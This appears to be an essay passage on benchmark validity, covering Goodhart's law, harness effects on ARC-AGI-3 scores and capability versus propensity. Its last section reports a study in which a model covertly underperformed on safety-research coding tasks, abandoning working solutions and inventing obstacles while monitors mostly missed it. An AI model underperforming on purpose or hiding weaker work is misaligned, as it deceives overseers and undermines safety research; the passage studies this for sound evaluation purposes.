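According to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. A developer whose reputation depends on the reading benchmark will keep the training methods that raise its score. Some of these will improve reading in general, and others will help only with four-option questions about newspaper articles. Bean and colleagues note that over time, selecting methods this way has much the same effect as contamination, even if no model is ever trained on the test questions. Developers can also choose which results to publish. Kearns cites evidence that selective reporting has distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard.

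Goodhart's law usually describes a measure drifting away from a fixed target, but *The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) argues that the target can change too. As researchers build systems to do well on a benchmark, they start to treat what it measures as the capability itself. After some years, "reading comprehension" may just mean answering the kind of question in the benchmark, without anyone noticing that something is missing.

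Kalaitzidis proposes that researchers state what a capability requires before they build the test, then check whether a system without the required mechanism could pass. This is useful for looking for shortcuts, such as answering reading questions without the articles. As a strict rule it is too demanding, because a machine like Block's could in principle pass any conversational test with a time limit. Dr A would also object that the proposal assumes a capability is a mechanism.

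Changing a concept to suit the instruments is sometimes reasonable. Physicists revised their idea of temperature as thermometers improved, but they could also use melting silver and steam engines to check whether a scale was wrong. The reading team needs a similar check that doesn't depend on the benchmark, such as the lawyers' count of mistakes.

### From under 1% to 100% on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a recent test on which scores rose very quickly. It is part of the series that began with François Chollet's coloured grids, and consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach it. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that people could solve all the games, while the leading models scored under 1%.

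By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). A harness is the software that shows the model the game and passes on its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The adapted one also preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories.

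The harness can affect a score more than the model does. The September version of GPT-6 Astra, using a medium amount of reasoning, scored 38.6% with the standard harness and 98.4% with the adapted one. Voudouris and colleagues would say that the two scores belong to different systems. The adapted harness seems the fairer test of the ability to learn an unfamiliar game, because people who play the games don't forget their reasoning between moves. For comparing models from different companies, the standard harness has the advantage of treating them alike.

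OpenAI discovered the effect because the scores didn't fit other evidence. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game, so its low score on simple puzzle games was surprising. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when its reasoning was retained. In a nomological network, a result that conflicts with the expected relations is supposed to lead someone to check the test, as it did here.

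OpenAI had an interest in finding fault with a test on which its model did badly. But The Decoder reports that Chollet accepted the settings because they were available to all users and nobody had developed them for ARC-AGI-3. He thought they might make comparisons between companies uneven, but found this acceptable as long as everyone reports the settings and the cost.

The harness explains only part of the rise, since scores with the standard harness also went from under 1% to about 70% in eight months. The models may have become much better at exploring and working out rules. Developers may also have trained them on games like these, which would raise ARC-AGI-3 scores more than the ability to learn other things. Both could be true, and the scores alone can't distinguish these explanations. Testing the models on games of a very different design would help, and so would testing whether the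 high scorers also learn unfamiliar software more quickly.

ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra described each new game as a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state of play. It also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This is some evidence that the test measures understanding, because such play is close to what the designers wanted to measure and is unlikely to result from lucky guessing or blind searching. A researcher could also change one of the rules in the model's notes and check whether its moves change to match.

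The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, accepted that the system builds symbolic world models. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he says the main open question is how robust this ability is, and he expects problems with open-ended tasks in the real world, which is a doubt about content evidence. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill that a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and puzzle games cover only a small part of that.

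What a score shows also depends on the kind of system that took the test. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company Tufa Labs won a separate competition on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%, slightly more than GPT-6.2 Astra scored with the standard harness. A team that enters a competition can design its system for that test, so its score shows that a method for solving such games exists. A similar score from a general-purpose model that can also prove theorems and write software is better evidence of a general ability.

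People who took the March 2026 scores as evidence that language models couldn't learn the rules of a new environment should take the later scores as evidence that they can. The games may not require that ability after all, but in that case the low scores were never good evidence that the models lacked it.

### Scores that understate ability

The harness caused GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores, and nothing suggests that the model was holding back. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes a more troubling case. OpenAI staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during some safety research. They gave it matched coding tasks and varied the stated purpose. It completed about 10% of the graded items when they described the work as safety research, and about 16% when they described it as research to make models more capable. The earlier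 GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

Measuring the model's coding ability only on the safety version would have underestimated it by more than a third. The model's output did not disclose that the work was worse, and OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed it. The drop in performance was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks. It grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

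Voudouris and colleagues distinguish "capability", which is how behaviour varies with the demands of a task, from "propensity", which is how it varies with incentives, such as whether a request seems justified or whether someone appears to be watching. The two versions of the coding tasks made similar demands, so the gap of six percentage points reflects a propensity. Most benchmarks measure a mixture of capability and propensity, because their designers assume that the test-taker is trying.

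Examiners make the same assumption about people, which is usually safe when the candidate wants to pass. With a language model, examiners can test the assumption by presenting the same task with different purposes or different users and comparing the results. This comparison would miss a model that underperformed equally in every version, so even the 16% might be below what GPT-6 Astra can do.
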